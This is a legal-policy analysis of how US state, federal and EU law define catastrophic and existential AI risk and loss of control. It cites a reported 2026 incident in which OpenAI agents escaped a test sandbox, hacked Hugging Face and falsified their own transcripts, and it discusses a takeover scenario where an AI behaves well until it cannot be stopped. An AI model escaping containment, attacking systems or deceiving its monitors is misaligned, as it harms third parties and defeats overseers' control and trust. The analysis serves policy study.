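An event in July 2026 shows how these categories work. OpenAI announced that its AI technology had, on its own, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that two models were involved and that OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards for an internal test of their hacking ability. The test environment was supposed to be isolated,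 but the agent escaped and reached the internet (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

In everyday language this was a loss of control. It also resembles two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But conduct alone does not make an incident reportable. The first and third categories of incident require death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company does not normally cause. The second, on its natural reading, requires harm above the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

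The remaining issue is deception. The exception for evaluations probably does not excuse OpenAI, even though everything began in a test. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would trick or evade its own monitoring.

It is harder to say whether the models used "deceptive techniques." Breaking out through a security flaw is not obviously deceptive, but hiding the escape from monitors would be. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses unauthorized communication and tampering with infrastructure, either of which could involve concealment. Someone would then have to show that the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An autonomous attack on another company is fairly strong evidence of that, since the definition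 lists such attacks. OpenAI's duty to report under this definition would thus depend far more on the details of how its models got past its controls than on their attack on another company.

The breach would have been much easier to classify under earlier drafts of the two laws. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", so the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems might have been enough. The breach also fits well with two kinds of event that the original RAISE Act covered if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the critical failure of technical controls.

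One argument for the narrower definition is that a reporting duty with no minimum harm could overwhelm a small state office with reports of minor malfunctions. Another is that SB 53 has other ways to reveal such an event. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must send the state summaries of those assessments. But the summaries may come only every three months, and each developer writes them from its own view of what matters. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, weeks before the breach. Prompt outside reports are most useful for signs like these, but a developer would not have to report them as loss of control until somebody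 was hurt.

### Who can propose a different definition

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it does not have to consider whether 50 casualties is the right threshold, whether harm must come from one incident, or whether a takeover should count. The legislature can still amend that definition at any time.

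New York's procedure is broader. Its new office for frontier AI must publish a report every year from 2028, in which it may recommend changes to any part of the law, including the definition New York took from California.

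## Anthropic's draft federal bill: blocking a model only for an imminent catastrophe

Congress could displace both state laws before California or New York revises its definition. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds and the single-incident requirement. California uses that definition to determine what a developer must write about, and the draft also uses it to help determine when the government may stop a model.

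### How the government would get an order

The draft is unfinished. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the 37-page bill has an empty findings section and penalty amounts that are blank or in brackets. It doesn't name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length.

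The draft would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days. The developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Department of Commerce.

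Commerce could then petition one court, the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the California thresholds from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. It would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). If the court agreed, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

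Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question, including technical ones, "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and that Commerce would need its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft would also bar any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, although Cimino said that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls. States would lose their rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. State legislatures and state courts could not suspend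 a model because of catastrophic risk, which would also affect private plaintiffs seeking a suspension in state court.

### The same numbers with a different job

A low threshold makes developers publish more when it triggers a duty to publish, but it gives the government more control over developers when it triggers a power to block models. A high threshold for blocking gives the government less control. People who were content with 50 casualties as the threshold in California therefore have reason to object to the same number in the federal bill, and so do people who thought it too strict.

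Gaps in the definition also matter more under the draft than under California's law. A California developer need not describe a risk that falls outside the definition, but the legislature can still address that risk in another law. Under the draft, neither Commerce nor any other federal agency could block a model for such a risk. A state might be freer to act. It could argue that a law against gradual disempowerment does not concern "catastrophic risk", since the definition leaves gradual disempowerment out, and Cimino said that the draft resolves ambiguity in favor of the states.

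Many readers took the threshold for the number of deaths Anthropic considers acceptable. TechSpot remarked that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem." Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics called the proposal autocratic and accused it of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, answers that a threshold for blocking a release does not declare smaller harms acceptable. He is right about that, because governments punish and compensate many harms that they cannot prevent by closing a business, and Cimino said that companies would remain liable for harm below the threshold. But the critics have a point about prevention, because the draft would remove several other ways to stop a model that might kill 49 people.

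A single threshold suits a power to stop models less well than a duty to publish, because whoever orders a stop must weigh the losses it causes against the harm it might prevent. Suppose that a 45-day suspension costs a developer and its users $1 billion, and that each life is valued at $10 million, a round figure close to those US agencies use. An incident that kills 60 people would then do $600 million of harm, so a suspension would not be worthwhile even if the incident were certain. Human extinction would kill eight billion people and do $80 quadrillion of harm, so a suspension would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 80 million. Few judges would let 60 people die to save a company money, but even if they reject these dollar values, the probability needed to justify an order falls steeply as the stakes rise.

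The draft makes no such adjustment. It would require the court to consider the harm that an order "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Judges normally weigh both sides before they grant an injunction and might do so anyway, but a developer's lawyers could use the one-sided wording to argue against an order.

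### How soon is imminent?

California's definition requires a risk to be foreseeable and material, but the harm may be years away. Under Anthropic's draft, a court could block a model only if the risk were also imminent, which Mowshowitz called an "absurdly high bar", as Novara Media reported. Neely expects the bill's success to depend on details such as the meaning of "imminent".

Cimino compared the proposed power with how courts handle urgent risks from workplaces and chemicals. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement procedures can remove it. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical risk as imminent if injury is likely before a final rule can protect people. Neither law sets a number of days. Under the chemicals law, if a rule takes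 two years to write, an injury expected in one year can be imminent. Both laws treat only emergencies as imminent and leave slower dangers to inspectors and rule-makers.

Anthropic's own plan had a similar structure. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, suggested that an agency might act whenever an assessment found that a deployed model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. Imminence mattered only as a reason to allow provisional remedies or speed up a lawsuit. The draft bill made imminence a condition for any blocking order. Commerce also could not set standards for what counts as a safe model, as Hashim notes, so there would be no slower procedure for dangers that are serious but not yet imminent.

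Whether that matters depends on timing. Let *w* be how far ahead of a harm a court will call it imminent, *d* the time that Commerce and the court need to produce an order, and *p* how long before the harm someone must stop the model for this to do any good. An order can prevent the harm only if

w > d + p

In the recoverable disaster, *p* may be close to zero. If the AI system is running the attack on the hospitals, shutting it down interrupts the attack. A court that looks two weeks ahead and acts within a few days could then prevent most of the deaths. In the existential scenarios, *p* is much larger.

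#### The extinction pandemic

Suppose a model gives the group the last instructions it needs in January, and the group spends ten months making the pathogen and releases it in November. If a court considers a catastrophe imminent only when it is within 60 days, Commerce can't win an order until September, eight months after the group stopped needing the model. Police might still find the laboratory, but an order against the developer can no longer prevent this pandemic. It might prevent the next group from starting.

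The order had to come before January to be useful. Before then, Commerce probably could not name the group or a date. It could show only that the model could give such help and that its safeguards were weak, which is the kind of evidence a capability trigger uses.

A court could make the draft workable by asking whether the danger is imminent, rather than whether the deaths are. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about a federal waste law, the US Supreme Court endorsed the view that a threat must be present now, although people may not feel its impact until later. On that reading, a public model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen poses an imminent risk from the day of its release. But the waste law covers waste that "may present" an imminent danger, which is looser than requiring proof of one. A developer could also defeat the petition by proposing a better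 filter as an alternative, and the court would then have to judge whether the filter would work.

#### The bloodless takeover

In the bloodless takeover, an order would be useful only while people can still switch the system off. Their last chance may look like any other day, because a system that plans to take control has reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. The evidence is therefore likely to be weakest when an order would be most effective. An evaluator who examines the model every 180 days could also discover the change months late.

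By the time the evidence of a takeover is overwhelming, the company no longer controls the model, so a court achieves nothing by ordering it to shut the model down or fining it for refusing. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and ways of handling containment failures. These may protect against a takeover better than the blocking power does, because a model can escape from a test environment long before a takeover, while people can still respond.

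#### Gradual disempowerment

The single-incident clause already excludes gradual disempowerment, and the imminence requirement would still exclude it if Congress deleted that clause. If 1 percent of the remaining expected value is lost each month, the total loss passes 50 percent, the lower threshold that Greaves would accept, in the 69th month. One month earlier, the catastrophe is imminent by any ordinary meaning of the word, but 49.5 percent of the value is already gone. An order blocking a model at that point could save about half a percentage point in the following month, and only if stopping one company's model affected a process that involves thousands of firms and ministries.

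Only the Commerce Department could ask for an order blocking a model, and it answers to the president. If a small group seizing permanent power already ran the executive branch, nobody outside the group's control could start a case.

### Protection from speculative orders

The same arithmetic that makes a fixed threshold look crude also supports requiring imminence. If a one-in-80-million chance of extinction justifies a suspension, Commerce could suspend almost any advanced model, because nobody can show that the chance is lower. Little besides officials' good faith would limit that power. An imminence requirement makes the government point to something happening now, which a judge can test without deciding how likely AI is to end humanity.

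Developers have reason to want limits on when the government can block a model. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company then took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft mainly to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz dislikes the draft but also thought the government had acted in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" and damaged relations with allies.

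Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against misuse of that power. The company took a different position in 2024, when its letter on SB 1047, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, favored "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement." Cimino now says that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so strict that the government could never block a model in a real emergency.

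Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously, but he would have the government take a model down first and argue about it in court afterward. He argues that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, where one can weigh harms against benefits, while mistakes with frontier AI may lead to permanent loss of control over the future. He notes that even the workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notice to the employer.

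Both sides accept some court review but disagree about what must happen before a model goes offline. Under Anthropic's June framework, legislators could also restrain the government by limiting the agency to specified violations, requiring equal treatment of developers, and giving developers fast judicial review. These rules address favoritism and pretexts directly, without making the government wait until the harm is close. The best remaining reason to require imminence is that evaluations of distant harm are unreliable. That is a good reason to require it before blocking a model indefinitely, but a much weaker one before a 45-day pause that a court can reverse.

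### Where the draft stands

Safety advocates mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) requires licensed organizations to assess the largest developers, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI objected that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is today for a court to restrict a frontier model.

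Cimino replied that the draft translated the June framework and left out some of what Anthropic wants. He promised to revise the wording on state law to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but did not propose new numbers or offer to remove the imminence requirement. The draft had no sponsor, committee or bill number when it leaked.

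A separate Senate bill may overtake Anthropic's draft. Semafor described a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the senators' agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions. Cruz has said that the legislation concerns catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". That would include the extinction pandemic but, on its face, not a bloodless takeover or gradual disempowerment.

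## The US statute that defines existential risk as human extinction

The federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction." The definition that California, New York and Anthropic's draft share does not mention extinction. The Act's definition is much narrower than what Bostrom and Ord mean by the term, and the Act places no duty on any company.

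### Three definitions, before and after

The Act began as S. 4488, a bill introduced in June 2022 by Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat. The table compares the committee-amended bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022), with the enacted text in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code.

| Term | Senate bill, as amended in committee | Enacted text |
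|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction | The same |
| Global catastrophic risk | Risk of events or incidents that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization worldwide | Risk of events or incidents that could "significantly harm or set back" civilization worldwide |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that can cause significant harm to civilization worldwide or its destruction, "or lead to human extinction" | Threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to civilization |

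The definition of existential risk has no minimum probability, time limit or list of causes. It also doesn't require an event or incident, words that Congress used only in its definition of global catastrophic risk. It therefore covers a slow process that ends in human extinction a century from now as well as an asteroid impact that kills everyone.

Under the Act, global catastrophic risk covers worldwide harm whether or not people could recover from it. If a war left a few million survivors who could never rebuild, Ord would call it an existential catastrophe. The Act puts the risk of that war in the same category as the risk of a war from which the world recovers in twenty years. Both are global catastrophic risks.

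The third term, "global catastrophic and existential threat," has the lowest threshold, although it sounds the most alarming. Federal law defines "critical infrastructure" as systems vital to the United States, so a threat to the American power grid could meet the definition even if no other country were affected. A court might resist that reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when a statutory definition seemed much broader.

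The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), came out ten days before the Act became law and still described threats that could lead to human extinction. Neither the report nor the enacted text gives a reason for removing those words.

Congress also dropped a committee that a representative of the president would have co-chaired, gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and removed a report on whether the government could keep functioning after a global catastrophe. The new wording may reflect the concerns of a department that protects infrastructure, but that is a guess. The wording change has little practical effect, because anything that could kill everyone would also significantly harm civilization.

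### Duties for government only

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to send Congress a report on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years, with the first due by December 23, 2023. Each report must include expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also list potential threats, including very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will change over the next ten years. Where appropriate, it must recommend legislation.

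The Secretary must also add a strategy for protecting the population to each federal operational plan for disasters. The planners must assume that several levels of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the military can do little to help. They must work out how people will get food, water and shelter.

This planning duty applies to a "catastrophic incident", a term defined separately from existential risk that covers disasters causing extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". Extinction would qualify, but a plan to feed survivors would not help because there would be none. The only consequence of finding that a risk is existential is therefore that the Secretary must write about it.

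The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs concluded that the bill would have no regulatory impact and impose no mandates on the private sector. It approved the bill by voice vote.

### Is extinction easier to name when nobody stands accused?

The contrast with California suggests that legislators can easily include extinction in a legal definition when nobody has to prove a violation under it. Companies and their trade groups have good reason to contest the wording of SB 53's definition because it can lead to penalties, whereas a dispute over the 2022 Act's definition costs nobody any money.

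This explanation is only partly right, because the absence of duties may make extinction easier to name but does not guarantee that legislators will name it. The findings at the start of SB 53 do not ordinarily create duties either, yet they do not mention extinction. Congress also removed the word "extinction" from its definition of threats, although no company stood to gain from the change.

The subject of the Act may matter as much as its lack of duties. Its examples of threats include asteroids and supervolcanoes, which no industry produces. Only the phrase "emerging technologies" covers AI. A legislator could vote for the Act without suggesting that any particular company might kill everyone, which was hardly possible with SB 1047. With so few laws to compare, it is difficult to separate the effect of imposing no duties from that of implicating no particular company. Some later bills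 use the word "existential" without defining it, which postpones the question of proof.

The first assessment under the Act gives some idea of how hard that proof would be.

### How RAND assessed AI

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research center that the RAND Corporation runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they asked how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was.

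They interpreted the Act's definitions broadly. They noted that even "extinction" has competing meanings, since some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. They decided that existential risk and global catastrophe should involve more than the number of deaths, and considered four kinds of consequence: mortality, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes people's loss of control over their environment. Under this approach, a disaster that killed few people but brought civil society to a halt could be a catastrophe.

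That is a broad reading of a definition that mentions only extinction. The reading did no harm in a research report, but a company facing a penalty would have challenged it.

#### What they could estimate

The Act calls for separate estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it attaches no such condition to the estimate of combined risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues nevertheless chose not to make probabilities central to their work. They argued that the evidence on many of the hazards was too sparse, and that the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would be more misleading than informative. They concluded that global catastrophic risk was rising overall, but their key findings include no combined probability.

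| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Good on regional effects, weaker on global ones |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1 percent | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades |
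| Engineered pandemic | No reliable estimate | Little evidence |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

Over the 30 years that the Act specifies, these rates imply about a 1 in 500 chance of a supereruption and a 1 in 330,000 chance of an impact by an asteroid 3 km wide. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI. Willis and colleagues use "deeply uncertain" to mean that experts cannot agree on how to model the risk, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes.

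In a 2022 survey, 559 machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The medians in 2016 and 2019 surveys were 5 and 2 percent. None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk as the Act defines it, because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome, and the long run extends well past 30 years.

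In a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. A catastrophic outcome need not be extinction, so those figures don't estimate the probability of human extinction either.

#### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, whereas the other five hazards do physical damage directly. A malicious group could use AI to design a pathogen, or a faulty AI warning system could lead a government to believe that nuclear missiles were on their way. AI could also disrupt financial markets, elections and power grids. Willis and colleagues saw too little evidence that such effects would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they considered.

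They were more skeptical about an AI takeover. They wrote that its likelihood over a century was unknowable and that there was "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They thought it unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if people lost control of a highly capable system, and described such scenarios as thought exercises.

This does not fit well with their own framework. If loss of control over one's environment is a catastrophic consequence, then a lasting AI takeover is already a catastrophe, and nobody needs to explain what further damage the system would do. Their doubts about whether a takeover will happen are a separate matter.

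Those doubts also date from 2024, before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The breach makes loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though it was far from a world takeover.

For the other hazards, Willis and colleagues listed ways to improve response and recovery, such as stockpiling food and medical supplies in case of a nuclear war. For AI, they wrote that this step was "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. Their suggestions for AI were almost all preventive: safer design, human oversight, monitoring, the ability to withdraw a system, and perhaps a pause in development. The Act's planning duty is about response and recovery, so on RAND's assessment it is less useful for AI than for any of the other hazards.

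### Since the assessment

RAND announced the assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the first report was due. The assessment is the clearest result of the Act so far. PolicyRisk's *§821 Definitions*, a copy of the provision updated in September 2026, indicates that the definitions are still in force.

It is unclear whether the department has added the required strategies to its disaster plans, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its addition, and a further report is due within a year of the exercise. Neither deadline applies unless the department adds the strategy.

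The report is due every ten years, next around the end of 2033. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, praised the first assessment but recommended an update every year or two. Ten years is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, whose risk Willis and colleagues expect to stay constant. But it is much too long for AI, because the evidence on loss of control can change within a few years, as it has since 2024.

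RAND has continued to study the question outside the ten-year cycle. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US experts about which legal measures would best reduce the probability of catastrophes, including loss of human control. Their answers are closer to what a legislature would need before imposing duties on companies.

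### The five scenarios

| Scenario | Existential risk? | Global catastrophic risk? | "Global catastrophic and existential threat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recoverable disaster | No | No | Possibly, through infrastructure |
| 2. Extinction pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Bloodless takeover | No, unless extinction would follow | Probably | Probably |
| 4. Gradual disempowerment | No, unless extinction would follow | Doubtful on the wording, yes on RAND's reading | Probably |
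| 5. Permanent rule by a few | No, unless extinction would follow | Probably | Probably |

In the recoverable disaster, an attack kills 60 people and society recovers. The attack could still meet the enacted definition of a "global catastrophic and existential threat" if the hospital and power failures were systemic. It would not have met the Senate bill's definition, which required harm to civilization on a global scale.

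Only the extinction pandemic is plainly an existential risk under the Act. Unlike in California, this classification does not depend on how much the AI system helped, whether the group could have found the same information elsewhere, or whether all the deaths came from one incident.

Under the statute, a bloodless takeover by an AI system is an existential risk only if it "would result in" human extinction. If the system would eventually let humanity die out, the definition applies from the start, but applying it then would require predicting what the system will do decades later. Otherwise, the takeover is probably a global catastrophic risk, although a defender of the system could argue that it governs well and has not harmed civilization.

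Gradual disempowerment has no "event or incident", so on a strict reading of the Act it is not a global catastrophic risk. Willis and colleagues chose to include slow harms, such as the steady integration of AI into critical infrastructure. Benjamin Boudreaux, a team member, had warned at an earlier RAND event that AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and human agency. If the harsher form of the scenario ended with humanity slowly dying out, the Act would count it as an existential risk, whereas California's single-incident rule would exclude it.

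Permanent rule by a few would significantly harm civilization on almost any view, but the rulers would need their subjects alive, or at least have no reason to kill all of them. The Act would therefore treat such a regime as a global catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, whether it lasted ten years or forever. Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe only if it lasted forever.

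## The European Union: harm to society as a whole, without a death count

The US statute of 2022 mentions human extinction but places no requirements on companies. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that provide the most capable AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", a term broad enough to cover some catastrophes in which nobody dies. Its rules for these models do not mention extinction.

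### A definition without numbers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
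- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through products that other companies build on the models.

The EU definition sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, as California's does. The size of the harm still matters because the Act defines "risk" as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. California's definition treats a 1 percent chance of 60 deaths and a 1 percent chance of extinction alike. Under the Act, extinction is the far greater risk because it is more severe, which gives a regulator grounds to demand more care.

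The weak point in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is the phrase "high-impact capabilities". *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) calls the definition of that phrase recursive because it depends on what the best models can do at the time. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen, and three years later much better models exist. The old model is as dangerous as before, but its provider could argue that the danger is no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, though the provider may contest this. That presumption determines which models the rules cover, but it doesn't settle which of their dangers count as systemic.

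The Act's recitals explain its purpose but do not create duties by themselves. *Recital 110* gives examples of risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The largest harm on the list is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community." Human extinction would be a much larger harm, but it still qualifies because the list is not exhaustive. The drafters seem to have had in mind something closer to a power grid failure.

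The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" from the models' development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and the hardware that runs them. Providers must assess a risk even if it is only possible, whereas Anthropic's draft would let a court act only on an imminent one.

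### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Article 55 gives no method for assessing a risk to society as a whole. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supplied one in a chapter on safety and security. They drafted it over nine months, with comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. The appendices, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, name four "specified systemic risks" that every company signing the Code must assess:

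1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** risks from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds.
2. **Loss of control:** the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
3. **Cyber offence:** risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".
4. **Harmful manipulation:** risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers.

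Under this definition, loss of control does not have to involve death or property damage, or be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of the term and found that the Code's does not necessarily imply irreversibility, while several others describe a situation with no clear way to regain control. The Code's wording is better for prevention because it covers failures that people can still correct. But it puts a model that runs for an afternoon before engineers can stop it in the same category as one that nobody can ever stop, so the estimate of severity has to reflect the difference.

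Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples in the Code that includes risks to democratic processes and economic security and risks from "concentration of power". To judge whether a risk is systemic, they consider six contributing characteristics, such as whether it grows with a model's capabilities, whether it can set off chain reactions, and whether a few actors can cause disproportionate harm. Another is whether the risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse", meaning it creates lasting changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate, or are permanently irreversible."

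That is very close to what writers on existential risk mean by irreversibility, but its legal effect is modest. It is a contributing characteristic rather than an essential one, so a risk can be systemic without it. The Code also sets no stricter rule for permanent harms, although a company that estimated severity honestly would have to weigh permanence heavily.

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define tiers by what a model can do, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why. This is a capability trigger, since the company has to act before any harm occurs. It may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add protections, hold the model back or withdraw it. As in California, the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to the AI Office, the part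 of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The Code is voluntary, and Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines on the rules for these models are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that ignored loss of control would therefore not break the law simply by departing from the Code, but it would have to persuade the Commission that it had met Article 55 anyway, which would be difficult.

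### Reporting depends on a narrower definition

Once something has gone wrong, a different term applies. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
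- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to require a report, but the Act's list of four reportable outcomes omits harm to society as a whole and loss of control. Read literally, the Act requires a provider to assess the risk of losing control of a model, but to report an actual loss of control only if it leads to one of the four outcomes.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces this mismatch to the order in which legislators wrote the Act. They first wrote rules for AI systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They did not adapt the definition of a serious incident, so the reporting duty for models depends on a definition written for systems with a specific purpose.

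LawAI thinks the only part of the EU definition that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is "serious harm to property", and property in this context appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, OpenAI did not have to report the breach. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, expressly includes intangible property.

According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway, but Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission's guidelines fill part of the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code gives signatories five days to report one. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the reporting duty exists to tell regulators about systemic risks as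 they emerge. It cites details that suggest the breach was serious: about 1,200 agents were involved, some 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified their own transcripts.

The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, but an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the reporting duty, including the internal model's role. An incident that involved only unreleased models might not have to be reported. That gap matters for the bloodless takeover, because a system could escape its developer before the developer offered it for sale.

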